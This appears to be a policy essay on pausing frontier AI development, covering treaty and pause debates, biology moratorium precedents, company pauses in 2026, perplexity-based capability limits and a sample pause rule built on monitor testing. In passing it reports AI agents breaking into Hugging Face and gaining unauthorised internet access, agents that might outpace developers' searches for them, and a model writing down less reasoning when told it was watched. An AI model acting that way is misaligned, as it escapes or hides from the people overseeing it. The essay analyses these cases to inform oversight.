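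A lot of evidence supports the claim about present methods. The conclusion that everyone dies also requires that a system with the wrong goals would gain enough power to overcome all resistance, and that its goals would be incompatible with human survival. Scher and colleagues find this plausible and say they don't fully defend their view of how hard alignment is. The automated researchers' results are slight evidence against the claim that no present method could work, but those researchers fixed known faults in models too weak to threaten anyone, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about systems that don't exist yet.

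A person can support the treaty without being certain that AI would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments impose strict precautions on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. They accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. It would also be intrusive, since nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

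### A year or two, or many years?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely.

Lifland replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2040 scenarios. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI doing much of the work. He wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

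Amodei and Lifland would both continue rather than let China win, so they differ less about rivals than it seems. They disagree mainly about how long safety will take. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. Scher and colleagues report that he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, so a pause that halved the risk would greatly reduce it but still leave 5 to 12.5%. Lifland asks how long it would take to make the risk very small, and neither he nor Amodei can point to a measurement.

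Even Amodei's shorter estimate is a problem for a slowdown without China. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a two-year delay would use up the lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei's answer is to hold China back by limiting chip sales and better protecting models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to seek an agreement.

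An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development looks difficult. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is far from a treaty but shows that they can reach some agreement on AI.

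Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Lifland. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, rather than pause its development.

### Could safeguards make the outcome worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne question whether safeguards help, which most people on both sides assume. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, which means she will fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse.

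Their argument about AI has the same form. Some serious failure will happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be. Safeguards postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure happens. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, so we shouldn't provide safeguards.

The argument survives some doubt about whether failure is certain. Suppose that without a safeguard AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, the threshold that Cappelen and colleagues use for a failure. With the safeguard, it either never fails or fails years later and kills 10 million. If s is the chance that it never fails, the safeguard saves lives only if

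(1 − s) × 10,000,000 < 10,000

so s must be above 99.9%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can get that good, because they depend on fallible programmers, regulators and operators. They add that safety needs precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do damage by acting almost at random.

But this calculation assumes that the early failure is the only one. If people repair the system and keep making it stronger, the late failure may happen as well. Let r be the chance of that. Without the safeguard, the expected number of deaths is

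10,000 + r × 10,000,000

If r is 30%, the safeguard needs only about a 70% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack worse, because it now hits the town, but we should obviously still save the village. They accept this, but reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will come anyway. They also suggest that safeguards might bring the final disaster closer by making AI look safe, which would attract money.

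Their argument is strongest if an early failure would make people stop for good, and the little evidence we have suggests it wouldn't. The July break-in killed nobody and was far below their threshold, but it was a clear warning. OpenAI paused some of its work for weeks and then resumed it. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that only a severe failure would make people stop. They call this reply somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

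Other safeguards break the link between safety and power. Handles on the cliff would help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she fell, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that these could be a great idea. A limit on training is like keeping her near the ground. They also mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, so the argument can support a pause. It counts most against a safeguard that mainly makes people comfortable building more powerful AI.

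### Facts that could change minds

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it concerns questions that people could investigate:

| Question | Would favour continuing | Would favour stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety methods carry over to stronger systems? | Fixes from one generation also prevent failures that nobody had a benchmark for | Each generation fails in new ways that the old fixes miss |
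| Do rivals respond to a pause? | They carry on at full speed | They slow down or accept inspections |
| Does a pause store up progress? | Capabilities jump soon after it ends | Progress resumes at its old rate |
| How much good requires stronger systems? | Doctors and scientists run out of uses for present ones | Present ones keep producing new treatments for years |
| Can people recover from a serious failure? | Developers find and stop escaped agents within hours | Escaped agents keep running for weeks |

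Researchers could start on the first question now by asking automated researchers to fix one generation's faults and then having outsiders look for new faults in the next. The question about recovery is harder. Stopping a weak agent quickly is encouraging, but it is little evidence that developers could stop an agent that can hide better than they can search.

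## What should start a pause, and what should end it?

Many people who oppose a pause today would accept one if the danger became clearer, and most people who want one now would eventually let it end. Both groups need a rule for what starts a pause, which work stops, who enforces it and what evidence would allow the work to resume. Biologists have more practice with such rules than AI developers do.

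### Precedents from biology

Scientists or governments have called for a stop to research in three fields. The first is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The second is gain-of-function research, which makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve. The third is mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

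| | Trigger | What stops | Enforcement | Condition for resuming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A letter from Paul Berg and ten other scientists about risky experiments | Adding certain toxin, drug-resistance or animal-virus genes to bacteria | None; scientists agreed to wait | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Most work resumed after 1975, under US guidelines from 1976 |
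| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Accidents at US government laboratories, after years of dispute over flu experiments | New federal funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Control of grants | A new federal policy | Funding resumed in December 2017, with extra review |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | A presidential order | Federal funding for "dangerous" work of this kind | Loss of grants for up to five years | A new federal policy, due within 120 days | The deadline passed without one |
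| Mirror life, 2024 | A risk assessment by 38 scientists | Making mirror bacteria, and research with that goal | None; an appeal to scientists and funders | Compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous | Some of the 38 gave up their own plans to make mirror cells |

The recombinant DNA moratorium worked best. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and other biologists feared that the bacteria would escape. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers met the condition for resuming partly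 by developing this new safeguard. US authorities relaxed the guidelines over the following years as researchers gained experience and no harm appeared.

AI companies have borrowed the idea of matching precautions to risk. But the biologists at Asilomar were a small group who mostly depended on public grants, and few had products to sell. Weakened bacteria also don't try to escape containment. And the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar's success covered accidents but not misuse.

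The 2014 pause followed accidents, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Staff at one US laboratory may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and scientists at another site found forgotten vials of smallpox. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but both showed that good laboratories make mistakes. Officials then had trouble deciding which projects the pause covered. They first stopped about 20 and later let roughly half go ahead. A rule for AI models that are "likely" to be dangerous would be even harder to apply, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

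The government ended that pause by adopting a review process, and nobody had to show that the experiments were safe. The 2025 order sets the same kind of condition for ending its pause, so officials can prolong it by missing a deadline, even if nobody has learned more about the risk. Both measures also rely on federal grants, which would give a government little power over companies that raise money from investors.

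The appeal about mirror life is closest to the campaign against superintelligence, because both concern something nobody has made. The scientists behind it thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They feared it might spread without limit, because immune systems would fail to recognise it and it would have few natural enemies. But they had an easier case to make than critics of AI do, because no line separates safe models from dangerous ones as clearly as mirror cells differ from ordinary cells. Stopping the work on mirror cells also gives up little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them, whereas AI companies earn money from each step towards stronger systems.

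### Conditions proposed for AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban that lasts until there is scientific consensus and public support, but it sets no measure for either. In the latest AI Impacts survey, only a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less, so a consensus looks far off. But unless governments choose a measure before the ban begins, supporters and opponents of resuming will cite different surveys.

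In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore becomes less likely as the race gets closer, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

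OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that frontier training runs should continue only with a safety case. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wants companies' own safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Until shared standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

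### Who decided that work could resume?

OpenAI announced its first pause of 2026 on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes its new caution to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had stopped parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, were still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

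OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It had said that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment, but that statement didn't specify a result that would show the work was finished. METR had published its report on the break-in two days earlier, but it had investigated how the agents behaved, not whether the new safeguards were good enough.

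The September pause, which followed another agent's unauthorised internet access, was broader. OpenAI stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It stated this condition in advance, but only OpenAI can tell how confident it is. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, mention the pause in one sentence of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They write that it came at "a real competitive cost", but give no restart date or grounds for resuming.

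Anthropic also paused some riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter for both companies' pauses. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked that they act "proactively" next time, before agents get out of control.

Anthropic's delay in November was closer to that. Amodei's essay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, says the company decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, so it moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted this. UA.News reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Anthropic will delay the run further if security and safety have not improved enough by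 January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic announced a condition in advance, but the company also decides what counts as meeting it. A personal blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because its share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

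Someone with inside access could settle this by comparing the original schedule with the new one and reporting whether the January standard had been met or lowered. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) described evaluators to whom Anthropic had promised such access. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive details, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

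### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants US law to require much of this of every company at or near the frontier. His five principles are:

- Companies must assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before they sell it, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit the models. The government may block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure.
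- Companies must give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency may extend the wait.
- The government may block a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Federal law would be a minimum, and in most areas states could go further. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

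The waiting period, the most unusual of the five, gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successor. Without a wait, a company can immediately use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which may then arrive sooner. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only models with "significantly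 greater capabilities", a company could avoid the wait by releasing five small upgrades instead of one big one.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research. That is a fair criticism of the company's trial. An inspector would also find the line hard to draw, but could at least check records of which model each team used.

Lifland supports the first three principles and would like a longer wait. On the fifth, his group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and hours, whereas people will dispute whether safety has kept up with capability because the science of risk assessment is so weak. But a cap treats a company with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

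### A threshold for intelligence

Any rule that depends on capability needs a way to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes measuring how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better prediction.

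The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on some company code kept out of training. The last column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
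| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning, so that training gives models no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. Rodriguez adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

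The measure has serious weaknesses, and Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists several of them himself. Companies test on different data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although nearly three years separated them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

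Scores also depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 198. If one company's method divides the passage into 200 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.99, which is GPT-3.5's score. If another company's method divides it into 218 tokens, the average is 0.91, which is GPT-4's score. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the others.

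No one knows which abilities will appear at which perplexity score, either. Pachocki admits that the link between scores and abilities was not obvious in advance, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. Still, perplexity would reflect at least some of the progress from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. Used alongside direct tests of a finished model's abilities, it could prompt closer inspection.

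Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models.

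They set no first limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they don't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common measure, but he wants the law to decide, while Altman and Brockman write about standards that companies agree on. OpenAI as a whole isn't against legislation, though. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on capability.

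OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) already suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability and an international body to inspect systems above a threshold. Three and a half years later, OpenAI has published a possible scale for such a limit but has not proposed a number on that scale.

### One rule, written out

The invented laboratory could use a numerical rule. Suppose a monitoring program watches its research agent, and the monitor must pass a test with each new version of the agent. Outside testers have a copy of the agent attempt 300 forbidden acts, such as sending a file to an unknown address, and count how many the monitor misses. The numbers below are illustrative.

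- **Trigger:** the monitor misses more than 3 of the 300 acts, or the agent contacts an outside system without permission.
- **What stops:** training any stronger version, and using the present one to help design its successor.
- **What continues:** safety and security research, experiments below 1% of the computing power of the last full training run, and existing services, provided a person checks every output.
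- **Evidence for restarting:** the laboratory finds and fixes the cause, and the monitor then catches all of 300 new acts that differ from the first set.
- **Who judges:** evaluators whom a regulator appoints and pays from a levy on all developers. They publish the result, and the laboratory can comment on it but not veto it.
- **If the evidence never comes:** every six months the regulator publishes the failed results and considers whether a narrower pause would do, or whether a weaker agent would be easier to monitor. After two years the legislature votes on what to do. Until it decides, the pause continues.

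By the rule of three, catching 300 such acts without a miss supports the claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. A monitor that misses exactly 1 in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the laboratory could retake the same test, that monitor would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The pause rule should therefore require each new attempt to use twice as many acts as the last, which keeps the total chance of a lucky pass at about 5% however often the laboratory tries.

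Good monitors will sometimes fail too. One that misses only 1 in 1,000 acts has about a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 300. The laboratory would then lose a few weeks to the larger test, which is acceptable if a wrong restart could be disastrous. Passing justifies resuming with this version, but it doesn't justify claiming that the agent is safe in general.

The last part of the rule is the most debatable. If the pause ended automatically after two years, a laboratory could wait it out without fixing anything. But a pause that continues automatically can become an indefinite halt if the legislature never votes, much as a missed deadline prolonged the gain-of-function pause. Letting it continue seems better here because the pause is narrow and the laboratory can still work towards passing. The case for an end date would be stronger for a ban on all frontier research, which would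 cause far greater losses.

### When the threshold gets in the way

OpenAI changed its rules in 2025 to account for less careful competitors, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a reason to tolerate such changes. He says companies should treat their early commitments as first attempts to test and improve, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggests judging companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

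The recombinant DNA guidelines support him, since the authorities changed them repeatedly as they learned more. But a company that changes a threshold just before its next model would cross it is probably doing so because the threshold is inconvenient, not because it has learned more about the danger. To guard against this, the laboratory's rule could apply any change only to versions whose training hasn't begun, and require the regulator to publish the reasons first. The regulator would still need the power to tighten the rule at once if someone discovered a new danger.

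Competition is harder to deal with. Every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will accept some of these losses, since Anthropic delayed its run even though leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI paused after its agents escaped, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November, during its delay. Altman and Brockman complain that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

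A law solves this problem within one country, but the laboratory's rule would need another clause to cover rivals abroad. If the regulator found that a foreign company had a stronger model and no comparable safeguards, it could let the laboratory train only until its own model was as strong. The regulator would have to publish its evidence, because otherwise a rumour about a rival would be enough to end any pause.
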